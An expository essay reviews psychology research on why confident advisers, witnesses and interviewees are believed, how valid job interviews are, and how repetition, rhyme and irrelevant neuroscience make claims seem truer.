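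People may prefer confident advisers because they dislike hesitant people or because they dislike advice that admits the future is uncertain. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons distinguished between these explanations in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who described one outcome as more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

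An adviser can therefore state a 65% chance firmly without losing credibility. This is hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's results, since their moderate adviser also gave numerical probabilities. Perhaps their students preferred the extreme adviser because they saw that his forecasts were closer to the outcome most of the time, not because they disliked uncertainty.

### What jurors make of a confident witness

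In 1972 the US Supreme Court named an eyewitness's confidence as an important predictor of accuracy (Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth, 1989). *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt* (Slane and Dodson, 2022) combined 35 studies in which people playing jurors judged a case with a more or less confident eyewitness. Greater confidence raised their belief in the witness's accuracy and the defendant's guilt by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the measure. If judgments follow a bell curve, the average juror who heard a confident witness would be more convinced than about 58% to 64% of those who heard a less confident one. The effect is modest but could matter in a close case.

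Confidence may also help expert witnesses only up to a point. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, showed each of 299 students one of three versions of filmed testimony in which an expert predicted that a convicted murderer would be violent again. In the low-confidence version, the expert's voice quivered, and he corrected himself and asked the lawyer to repeat questions. In the medium version, he spoke clearly at a moderate pace and said he was "reasonably certain". In the high version, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said he was "certain".

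The students rated the medium-confidence expert the most credible, with the high-confidence expert close behind and the low-confidence expert far below both. They found the medium-confidence expert more likeable and more trustworthy than the high-confidence one, but did not rate him significantly higher on knowledge.

This looks like a peak at medium confidence, but the students did not rate the high-confidence expert as significantly more confident than the medium one. The actors' louder, faster speech may simply have irritated them. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that visible nervousness harms an expert, but only weak evidence that too much confidence does. It would also be reasonable to mark an expert down slightly for claiming certainty, because nobody can be certain that a person will commit another violent crime.

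The students' ratings of the expert's trustworthiness and knowledge predicted how likely they were to recommend a death sentence. Once the analysis included those ratings, how confident and likeable they found him made no detectable difference. If his manner affected their recommendations, it was probably mainly by making him seem more trustworthy or knowledgeable.

### Confidence at the lineup

Psychologists long advised courts that an eyewitness's confidence revealed little about accuracy. Smith and colleagues cite a 1984 review in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation between the two. In 2012, New Jersey adopted instructions telling jurors that confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy. Wixted and Wells argue in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017) that this advice is wrong about confidence at the first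 identification, if the police run the procedure properly.

In a typical photo lineup, the witness sees a picture of the suspect among at least five *fillers*, people whom the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells call conditions "pristine" when the lineup is the first test of an uncontaminated memory, the suspect does not stand out, the officer does not influence the witness, and the witness immediately says how confident they are. In laboratory experiments, people watch a film of a staged crime and then see a lineup that may or may not include the culprit.

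Part of the disagreement is about how to count errors. Earlier researchers usually counted the choice of a filler as a mistake, which it is. But police do not charge a filler, so a court needs to know how often witnesses are right when they pick the suspect:

accuracy = guilty suspects picked / (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked).

By this measure, witnesses in 15 experiments were right 97.1% of the time when they were 90% to 100% confident, and 63.7% of the time when they were 0% to 20% confident.

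A correlation can also make a useful cue look weak. In a 2006 study by Neil Brewer and Wells, accuracy rose from 26.6% at the lowest level of confidence to 84.9% at the highest, counting choices of fillers as errors. But the correlations between confidence and accuracy in the study's two sets of lineups were only 0.32 and 0.36.

In most of these experiments, the culprit was in half of the lineups. Real police may have the wrong suspect more often. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes discuss a field study with the Houston police that estimated that 65% of lineups contained an innocent suspect. The estimate comes from a statistical model, because nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty. The table applies Bayes' rule to the averages from the 15 experiments. It changes only the share of guilty suspects and assumes that witnesses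 respond to each kind of lineup as they did in the laboratory.

| Lineups that contain the culprit | Accuracy at high confidence | Accuracy at low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

Even a very confident witness is therefore weaker evidence if police put people in lineups on a hunch.

Unfair lineups also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. In one experiment, the innocent suspect was a retouched photograph of the culprit, and confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time. In another, only the suspect had the culprit's distinctive feature, such as a black eye, and confident witnesses were right about 66% of the time, compared with 86% in fair lineups. Wixted and Wells could not explain why accuracy in that experiment was lower than usual even in the fair lineups.

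### How a hesitant witness becomes a certain one

Jurors usually see an eyewitness months or years after the original identification. Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes at a photo lineup before picking Ronald Cotton and saying "I think this is the guy". The police then told her things that seemed to confirm her choice, and her confidence grew. In court in 1985, she confidently identified Cotton as the man who had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

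Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield had demonstrated this effect of feedback in experiments by 1998. *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later*, a meta-analysis, describes how feedback suggesting that a witness was right or wrong distorts the witness's later reports of how certain they were and how good a view they had. The witness may be entirely sincere. Slane and Dodson found no sign that mock jurors gave less weight to confidence at trial than to confidence at the lineup. In lens model terms, the jurors gave the cue the same weight even though its ecological validity had probably fallen.

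Critics dispute how far courts can rely on even the first statement of confidence. Wixted and Wells cite Brandon Garrett's review of wrongful convictions as evidence that in most cases where DNA later cleared a misidentified person, the witness was unsure at first. But Garrett and his co-authors explain in *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz et al., 2020) that the records don't show this. In 34 of the 161 cases with trial records, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In others, witnesses had first picked a filler or nobody, or said that they never saw the culprit's face. Only four cases had a recording of the entire identification procedure, so some of the mistaken witnesses may have been highly confident from the start.

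Berkowitz and colleagues accept that low initial confidence is a warning sign, but they worry that high confidence may reflect contamination before the lineup. For example, an assault victim might see an arrested man's photograph in the newspaper and then confidently pick him out at the police station. They also cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

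Other critics think confidence is useful in more cases than Wixted and Wells suggest. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund argue that confidence can indicate accuracy even when conditions are not pristine, and that a jury may learn more from how confident the witness was than from whether the police followed every recommendation. The results for unfair lineups partly support them, since confident witnesses were still more accurate than unsure ones in some of those lineups. But a jury that expected 97% accuracy from confident witnesses in such conditions would convict too readily.

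### When listeners learn of an error

If jurors treat confidence as a claim about accuracy, a mistake should hurt a confident witness more than a hesitant one. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the first, as described in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left. Students believed the certain witness more when there was no error, but the unsure witness more when there was one.

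In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. At first they believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible. This similar result is reassuring because the first experiment had only about 12 students per version.

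MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed in 2008 that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they have evidence about how the speaker's confidence relates to accuracy. On this view, the confidence heuristic is a starting assumption that listeners will revise. But everyone in the experiments read about the witnesses' errors, whereas listeners outside the laboratory often have to look for errors themselves.

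Sah and colleagues compared these situations. In their first experiment, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs and received lottery tickets for accuracy. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen better photographs, then suggested an answer. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% sure on average, and was either always right or always wrong in the first five rounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of those rounds. The second experiment, with 377 people, had a similar condition with free feedback. The table shows how credible people found each adviser.

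| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and sure | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy mattered most in both experiments, and people were hardest on advisers who were sure and wrong. They rated the accurate but unsure adviser significantly lower than the accurate and sure one only in the first experiment. However, these advisers were very easy to judge. One who was 95% sure was wrong five times in a row, whereas Price and Stone's overconfident adviser was right three times out of four.

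Other participants in the second experiment received no feedback. They moved their guesses, on average, 93% of the way towards the sure adviser's answer but only 60% of the way towards the unsure adviser's. Whether the adviser was right made no difference, since these participants had no way of knowing.

In a third condition, people could buy feedback on the adviser's accuracy. With an unsure adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% with a sure one. Confidence thus made listeners less likely to discover a bad record. The feedback cost one lottery ticket, half the maximum a participant could earn from a photograph, so declining it was often sensible. But checking is most useful when people are about to rely heavily on the advice, and they relied more on the sure adviser. Those who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a sure adviser's answer and 42% of the way towards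 an unsure one's. Those who bought it gave the two almost equal weight, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Pundits and their audiences

Checking a political commentator's predictions is harder still, because they are often vague and take years to come true or fail. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions precise enough to score, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They gave more than 80,000 probability estimates, usually by dividing 100% between three possible outcomes, such as more, less or about the same economic growth.

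On average, the experts would have been more accurate if they had given all three outcomes the same probability. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they considered certain or nearly certain did not. Specialists did little better on their own subject than experts from other fields.

Tetlock found larger differences in how the experts reasoned. Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, he called experts who explained events with one favourite theory "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Hedgehogs made bolder predictions, while foxes doubted themselves more and were more accurate and better calibrated. The experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

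This suggests that journalists and audiences reward confidence, but fame may itself make people overconfident, or editors may favor simple theories because such theories make clear stories. The experts gave Tetlock their estimates anonymously, which makes it less likely that they were performing but also means that the estimates are not a direct record of what they told the public.

In 2013 Jadrian Wooten and Ben Smith, then at Washington State University, reported that they had searched more than a billion tweets for predictions about the 2012 baseball playoffs and the following Super Bowl. They judged confidence by wording, so predicting that one team would "annihilate" another counted as more confident than predicting that it would "beat" it. They estimated that a professional pundit would gain about 3% more followers by predicting every baseball game correctly, but 17% more by being confident.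 For amateurs the figures were about 7% and 20%.

These estimates are based on correlations, and pundits come nowhere near a perfect record. Followers may also know that a loud pundit is no more accurate but enjoy the insults.

### Competition for clients

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, created small markets in which advisers tried to sell their advice. In one experiment advisers competed with each other for customers, and in another each adviser was paired with a customer. The advisers were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, and competition made them more so.

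Some advisers may exaggerate on purpose to attract clients, which Van Zant (2021) calls strategic overconfidence. But an audience can end up with overconfident advisers even when everyone is honest.

1. The analysts differ in skill. On average they are right 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.
2. Each analyst honestly estimates his or her own accuracy. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 8 points. Stated confidence therefore also averages 60%, with a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, and the group as a whole is neither overconfident nor underconfident.
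3. The audience has no track records, so it listens to the most confident tenth. If confidence follows a bell curve, these analysts are on average 17.5 points above the mean, at 77.5%.
4. Only 6²/10², or 36%, of the variation in confidence comes from skill, and the rest is error. The chosen analysts' accuracy is therefore above average by only 36% of 17.5 points, or about 6 points.

The audience now hears from analysts who are 77.5% sure and right about 66% of the time. Choosing them by confidence was sensible, because analysts picked at random would have been right only 60% of the time. The audience's only mistake would be to expect them to be right 77.5% of the time.

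The gap can then widen. Analysts whom nobody hires may leave the profession, and newcomers may learn how an expert sounds from those who remain. An analyst who wins clients after a bold prediction may also take this as a sign of good judgment, long before anyone knows whether the prediction was right. Average confidence would rise over time with no increase in skill, and still nobody would have lied. Published track records would slow the process by letting the audience choose on accuracy, provided that people looked at them. (Forecasting tournaments keep such records.)

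This simple model cannot explain all of Tetlock's results. In the model, popular analysts are overconfident but more accurate than average, because skilled analysts tend to be more confident. But Tetlock's hedgehogs were bolder and less accurate than his foxes. If devotion to one theory makes experts more confident and worse at forecasting, an audience that favors confident experts will get worse forecasts than one that chooses experts at random.

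## Job interviews

Like an investor choosing between advisers, an employer choosing between applicants gets the best evidence about the choice only after making it. Most employers interview applicants before choosing, and some people interview far better than they work.

In an *unstructured interview*, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, may ask each candidate something different, and ends with an overall impression. Before a *structured interview*, the employer works out what the job involves and writes questions about it. Each candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on a scale that describes poor, fair and good answers. The interviewer may ask for an example from the past, such as a time when the candidate calmed an angry customer. The interviewer may also describe a situation and ask what the candidate would do, or test the candidate's knowledge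 of the job.

Job interviews can be more or less structured. In *Structured interviews*, Huffcutt and Murphy count 18 possible structuring features, of which interviews use about six on average. For instance, interviewers may score each answer immediately or wait until the end, and employers may or may not allow follow-up questions.

### How well interviews predict performance

For more than twenty years, the standard estimates of the correlation between interview ratings and job performance were 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. By Dunlap's formula, the higher-rated of two interviewees would be the better worker 67% of the time with structured interviews and 62% with unstructured ones. Both correlations came from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994),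 which pooled 245 correlations from 86,311 people. Before statistical correction, the averages were much lower.

| Average validity | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Corrected for noise in the measure of job performance | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Also corrected for range restriction | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Revised estimate by Sackett and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Sackett and colleagues accept the first correction but consider the second far too large. Its size depends on how much less interview scores vary among the people in a study than among all applicants. McDaniel and colleagues had this information for only 14 of the 245 correlations and applied the average to all of them. Such information normally comes from studies that interview applicants and later measure the performance of those who get the job. But in about 80% of validity studies, researchers assess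 people who already work for the employer. The employer didn't use these interviews to hire them, so their scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' would.

Suppose a firm hires the top half of applicants on a written test, and the test correlates at 0.5 with an interview that researchers conduct later. Among those hired, the spread of test scores is 60% of what it was among the applicants. The spread of interview scores falls only to

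√(1 − 0.5² × (1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.92,

or 92%. Correcting for this would raise the interview's validity by about 9%, whereas the disputed correction raised it by about 40%.

Sackett and colleagues therefore left out the second correction wherever they had no sound basis for it. On the 1994 data alone, this would have given 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones. They then averaged in newer data from *Moving Forward Indirectly* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2014), where the observed averages were 0.36 and 0.13. So leaving out the correction for range restriction explains only part of the fall from 0.38 to 0.19 for unstructured interviews, and the newer data explain the rest.

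The revision also changed the ranking of hiring methods. Schmidt and Hunter had put work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, first at 0.54, followed by structured interviews and cognitive ability tests, both at 0.51. In the new list, structured interviews came first at 0.42, ahead of job knowledge tests at 0.40. Work samples fell to 0.33 and cognitive ability tests to 0.31. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, later put cognitive ability tests at 0.23. They report that some practitioners were relieved, because they had never matched the old figures in their own work.

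Other researchers reject the new ranking. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the advice to leave studies of current employees uncorrected. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the ranking "flawed and misleading". They argue that, without the correction, one method may look better than another because selection had narrowed its scores less. Sackett's team has rebutted this criticism, but the dispute continues, and it matters most for comparisons between interviews and tests. Structured interviews had higher observed validity than tests in both the 1994 and the 2014 data, although unequal selection could explain some of the gap.

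Even if 0.42 is the right average validity for structured interviews, the estimates vary so much between settings that about one structured interview in ten would have a validity below 0.18, slightly worse than the average unstructured one.

Another concern is that the criterion in these studies is usually a supervisor's rating, as *Interpreting validity evidence* (2023) points out. The supervisor and the interviewer may simply both like an assured manner. Ambady and Rosenthal's study of silent teaching clips has the same weakness. Correcting for noise doesn't solve this, because it scales up the whole correlation, including any part that comes from shared taste.

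Studies of current employees may also miss much of what happens in a real interview, because people who already have the job have little reason to sell themselves.

### Self-promotion and flattery

Psychologists call a candidate's efforts to shape the interviewer's opinion *impression management*. The main tactics are self-promotion, such as dwelling on one's achievements, and flattery, which includes agreeing with the interviewer's views. Nonverbal behaviour such as smiling and eye contact can serve the same purpose.

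*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009) combined studies of candidates' appearance, impression management, and verbal and nonverbal behaviour. Impression management correlated at 0.47 with interview ratings but less strongly with later job performance. Unstructured interviews were especially open to these tactics. A 2014 review by Levashina and colleagues found that ratings in structured interviews still correlated at 0.26 with self-promotion and 0.13 with flattery.

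These correlations don't by themselves show that candidates fool interviewers, because people with more achievements have more to promote. *The Relation Between Deceptive Impression Management and Employment Interview Ratings*, a meta-analysis, found that deceptive tactics were on average "effectively unrelated to interview ratings". This may mean that lying doesn't work, or that it helped weaker candidates, who have more reason to lie, match better-qualified rivals. Melchers, Ingold and colleagues note that there is only limited evidence on whether self-presentation makes interviews less valid.

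Confidence also helps candidates, though it is harder to count as a tactic. Huffcutt and Murphy observe that some people can make their experience sound spectacular whether or not it was, and that interviewers who use careful rating scales can still be swayed. In 2013 Delroy Paulhus and colleagues reported that narcissists did well in simulated job interviews, largely because they promoted themselves so readily. Because nobody was hired, the study cannot show whether the narcissists would also have done the job well.

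A common type of structured question, which asks candidates to describe a past success, may even favour good talkers. Candidates must understand the question, choose the best example from memory, recall its details and turn them into a story, usually within seconds. Someone who does this slowly may lose marks for a reason unrelated to the job. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest taking candidates through the memory in small steps, as lawyers do with witnesses.

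### When manner is part of the job

A sales representative has to make a good impression on strangers, and an interview is a fair sample of that work. Interviewers who favor a lively, persuasive candidate for a sales job are therefore judging substance. Choosing a tax accountant for the same qualities is mostly a mistake. Huffcutt and Murphy describe a technically excellent accountant who seems distant and loses the job to someone more engaging but less capable.

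Charm predicts performance better in some jobs than in others (in lens model terms, its ecological validity varies), so a good interviewer would adjust how much weight to give it. There is some evidence that interviewers do this, as self-promotion influences them less when the job involves little contact with customers.

A structured interview makes the adjustment more deliberate because the employer must decide in advance which qualities the job needs. That decision, rather than any special resistance to charm, may explain why structured interviews have higher validity than unstructured ones. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* attributes at least part of their advantage to what they measure.

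### Interviewees who answered at random

Interviewers can feel well informed even when the answers are meaningless. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012), 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's average grade for a term. The interviewers knew the student's age, subject, year and courses. After the interview they also learned the student's earlier grade average, and that this was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university.

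A third of the interviewers could ask whatever they liked. The others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. For about half of these, the interviewee secretly switched to a rule after a break halfway through:

1. Take the first letters of the last two words in the question.
2. If both letters are between A and M, or both between N and Z, answer yes or choose the first option.
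3. Otherwise, answer no or choose the second option.

Under this rule, the answer to "Do you like hard classes?" would be yes and the answer to "Do you study every night?" would be no, regardless of the truth. The rule also keeps the answers reasonably balanced. Even if 70% of the words began with a letter from the first half of the alphabet, the two letters would come from the same half, giving a yes, only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

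Some interviewees worried that interviewers would notice their answers were random, but the interviews went smoothly. Interviewers rated on a four-point scale whether they had got valuable information for their prediction. The average rating was 3.31 after random answers, 3.00 after honest answers to the same type of question, and 3.12 after unrestricted interviews. Predictions made after random answers were no worse either. Their correlation with actual grades was 0.42, compared with 0.20 after honest answers and 0.29 after unrestricted interviews. The differences in ratings and correlations were not statistically significant.

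The interviewers in the random group had still heard ten minutes of honest answers. In a second experiment, 64 other students watched recorded interviews, half of which had random answers from start to finish. These students also found the random interviews just as informative as the genuine ones. The researchers then told them that half the recordings were random and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine.

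Dana and colleagues attribute this to *sensemaking*, people's ability to fit almost anything they hear into a coherent story. An interviewer who gets a puzzling answer can revise the story or ask follow-up questions until the answers fit. This could keep experienced interviewers confident in the method even though they learn very little from it.

Dana and colleagues also concluded that interviews can make predictions worse. In the first experiment, predictions had a validity of 0.31 after an interview. When the same people predicted the grades of a student they had not met, the validity was 0.61, close to the 0.65 they would have achieved by using earlier grades alone. The researchers call this *dilution*, because irrelevant information leads people to rely less on good information.

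This conclusion is less secure than the finding about random answers. The first experiment used only seven sets of grades, from five students, and participants always made their prediction without an interview second, after some practice. In the second experiment, interviews made no clear difference (0.28 with and 0.26 without). Earlier grades were a poorer predictor for those students (0.37), so there was less good information to dilute. The combined data still favoured predictions without interviews.

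Finally, the researchers described the procedures to 169 students and asked which would produce the most accurate predictions. Most (57%) ranked a random interview above no interview.

### The applicants Texas first rejected

In a survey by Puryear and Lewis, 61% of 107 medical schools said interviews were the most important factor in selecting students. Yet *A measurement perspective on affirmative action in U.S. medical education* describes the validity of traditional admission interviews as very low, partly because the ratings are unreliable.

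In 1979 a new Texas law made the state university's medical school in Houston take 50 extra students. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. DeVaul and colleagues (1987) compared them with the initially accepted students. According to Dana and colleagues, by the end of medical school and one further year of training, the two groups did not differ meaningfully in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours.

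Like the Army Air Forces' decision to train pilots regardless of their test scores, the law made it possible to see how rejected applicants would perform. But with only 50 students, the margin of error on the gap in average performance would be at least 0.28 standard deviations either way, too large to reveal a small difference. If the students accepted at first had interview scores 1.5 standard deviations higher, a validity of 0.19 would imply that they performed about 0.29 standard deviations better, which the comparison could easily have missed. A validity of 0.5 would imply a gap of 0.75, which would have been hard to miss. The case is therefore good evidence that the interviews were not highly valid, but it cannot show that they were worthless.

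They may also have picked up something that the school did not measure. *Comparison of communication skills between medical students* compared students admitted to the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden on academic merit with students admitted after interviews. The two groups had similar academic results, but the interviews may have reduced the number of students who communicated poorly. This would be a benefit, since talking to patients is part of a doctor's job. However, one of the researchers had chaired the committee that selected students by interview, and two others had been interviewers.

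## Statements and explanations that sound true

The style of a written claim can affect how true it seems. Repeating the claim, making it rhyme or surrounding it with technical terms can make it seem truer without adding any evidence for it.

### Repeated statements

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few students would have known which were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives two examples, one true and one false. The true one is that if a man in Malaysia goes to jail for being drunk, his wife goes too. The false one is that only technically advanced societies have divorce.

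In one study, students rated the truth of statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the other statements did not change. Repetition helped false statements as well as true ones, which is why psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*.

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies from before 2007. People rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones in the same test, and 0.39 standard deviations truer than they had rated the same statements the first time. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect, a share high enough to suggest that some nonsignificant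 results went unpublished.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, examined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that small studies reported larger effects. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Cohen's correlation between student ratings and learning shrank much more under similar scrutiny.

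The effect of repetition varied with what people were doing when they first saw a statement. If they were just reading it, or rating how interesting it was, the effect was above 0.4. If they had to judge whether it was true, the effect fell to 0.10, though Ye and colleagues cite evidence that this protection wears off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. When people were told that a particular statement was false, repetition on average made it seem less true. The effect was also smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia (0.41), perhaps because headlines make readers more skeptical or because researchers took less care to choose ambiguous ones.

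Paying people for accuracy does not remove the effect. This suggests that they misjudge the statement rather than knowingly rate it too generously.

### Whether knowledge protects

In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested whether repetition sways people only when they do not know the answer. They used one set of statements that most people could check against their own knowledge and another that most could not. Repetition raised belief in both. One falsehood that most people could check is "Lyon is the capital of France", an example from Schmidt and Heck (2026), *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*.

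Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of how people reach an answer. In one, readers search their memory and rely on how familiar the statement feels only if they find nothing. In the other, readers search their memory only if they have not already relied on familiarity.

Suppose a reader's search for the answer succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise she calls half of all statements true. Suppose also that familiarity makes her say "true" to 20% of the repeated statements to which she applies it, and to none of the new ones. Under either model she will accept 10% of new falsehoods. If knowledge comes first, repetition raises this only to

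0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 12%.

If familiarity comes first, it rises to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 28%.

She accepts 92% of repeated truths whether familiarity or knowledge comes first. So repetition makes her worse at telling true from false if familiarity comes first, but only makes her say "true" a little more often if knowledge does. The familiarity-first model fitted Fazio's data better, and the paper's title, *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, became a popular summary.

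That conclusion now looks too strong. Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments in which they varied the share of true statements. Repetition seemed to make people worse at telling true from false, but the knowledge-first model could also explain the results if people recognise truths more easily than falsehoods. This is a natural assumption, since a reader has to recall Paris and then notice the conflict to reject "Lyon is the capital of France".

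*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) makes the same change to the model and reports that the two versions fit the older data about equally well. A new experiment with 198 people added falsehoods that almost anyone would find absurd. Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and in absurd ones by 0.17, and the knowledge-first model fitted much better. But in a second experiment, a hint that helped people recall the relevant facts did not shrink the effect of repetition. Knowledge seems to protect people only partly from this effect.

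### Print, accents and rhymes

The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is fluency. People process a repeated statement more easily and mistake that ease for a sign of truth, much as the Harvard physics students mistook a smooth lecture for a good one. If that is right, anything that makes a statement easier to process should make it seem truer.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read, without repeating any of them. They showed 229 students 32 statements that placed a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in blue or red, which stood out against a white screen, and others were in paler colours such as yellow. Students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often, but the difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

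Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect of colour contrast on whether people judged statements to be true in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier without making the statements more believable. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had assumed.

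Other fluency findings have also failed to replicate. In 2010 Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar reported that people were less likely to believe trivia spoken in a foreign accent, but André Souza and Arthur Markman did not find this effect in 2013. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that students solved more trick questions when the print was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 people and found no such benefit.

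The effect of rhyme looks more durable, though it has been tested less. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings and replaced the last word of each with a synonym, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*. "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". The two researchers reported in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000) that people judged the rhyming versions more accurate as descriptions of human behaviour. The American Scholar calls the effect about as small as a reliable effect can be.

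In an earlier paper, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) found that people considered the rhyming and non-rhyming versions of sayings equally easy to understand. Rhyme may still have made the sayings quicker to take in, or people may have found them more pleasing. The effect of rhyme on how true the sayings seemed shrank when the researchers warned people to separate wording from meaning. Readers can evidently set rhyme aside when they think of it, while general warnings are less effective against repetition. PsyPost describes a similar effect for mirrored phrases such as "all for one and one for all".

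### Why familiarity is often a fair clue

Believing what sounds familiar makes some sense. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so people who get the answer right all repeat the same thing, while those who get it wrong usually disagree with one another.

Suppose four acquaintances independently name the capital of some country. Each has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving each of four wrong ones. The listener will hear the right answer at least once with probability

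1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97%,

and any particular wrong answer with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

Years later, the listener has forgotten the conversation and sees one of the five answers, picked at random, in a quiz. The answer has a 20% chance of being right before the listener considers whether it sounds familiar, and a 41% chance if it does.

Familiarity is a useful sign of truth only when it comes from hearing independent speakers who are right more often than not. Hearing one person repeat a claim four times adds no evidence, and advertising or rumour can make a falsehood more familiar than the truth. In experiments on illusory truth, the researcher chooses which statements to repeat, so familiarity is no longer linked to truth. These experiments therefore cannot show that people would do better to ignore familiarity in everyday life.

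There is some evidence that people adjust. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn from experience that ease and truth go together. To test this, he gave them practice with statements in which the easy ones tended to be false. Afterwards the usual effect reversed, and the lesson carried over from easy-to-see colours to repeated statements. (His experiments relied partly on colour contrast, whose ordinary effect on belief is now in doubt, so an independent replication would be welcome.)

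### Irrelevant neuroscience

Text can also gain credibility from material that makes it harder to read. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to judge explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. A circular one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding.

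Both explanations also came in a version that credited brain scans and mentioned frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This adds nothing, because every mental process happens somewhere in the brain, and the location would suit either explanation. People rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3. The table gives the average ratings for 81 people with no training in neuroscience.

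| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular | −0.73 | 0.16 |

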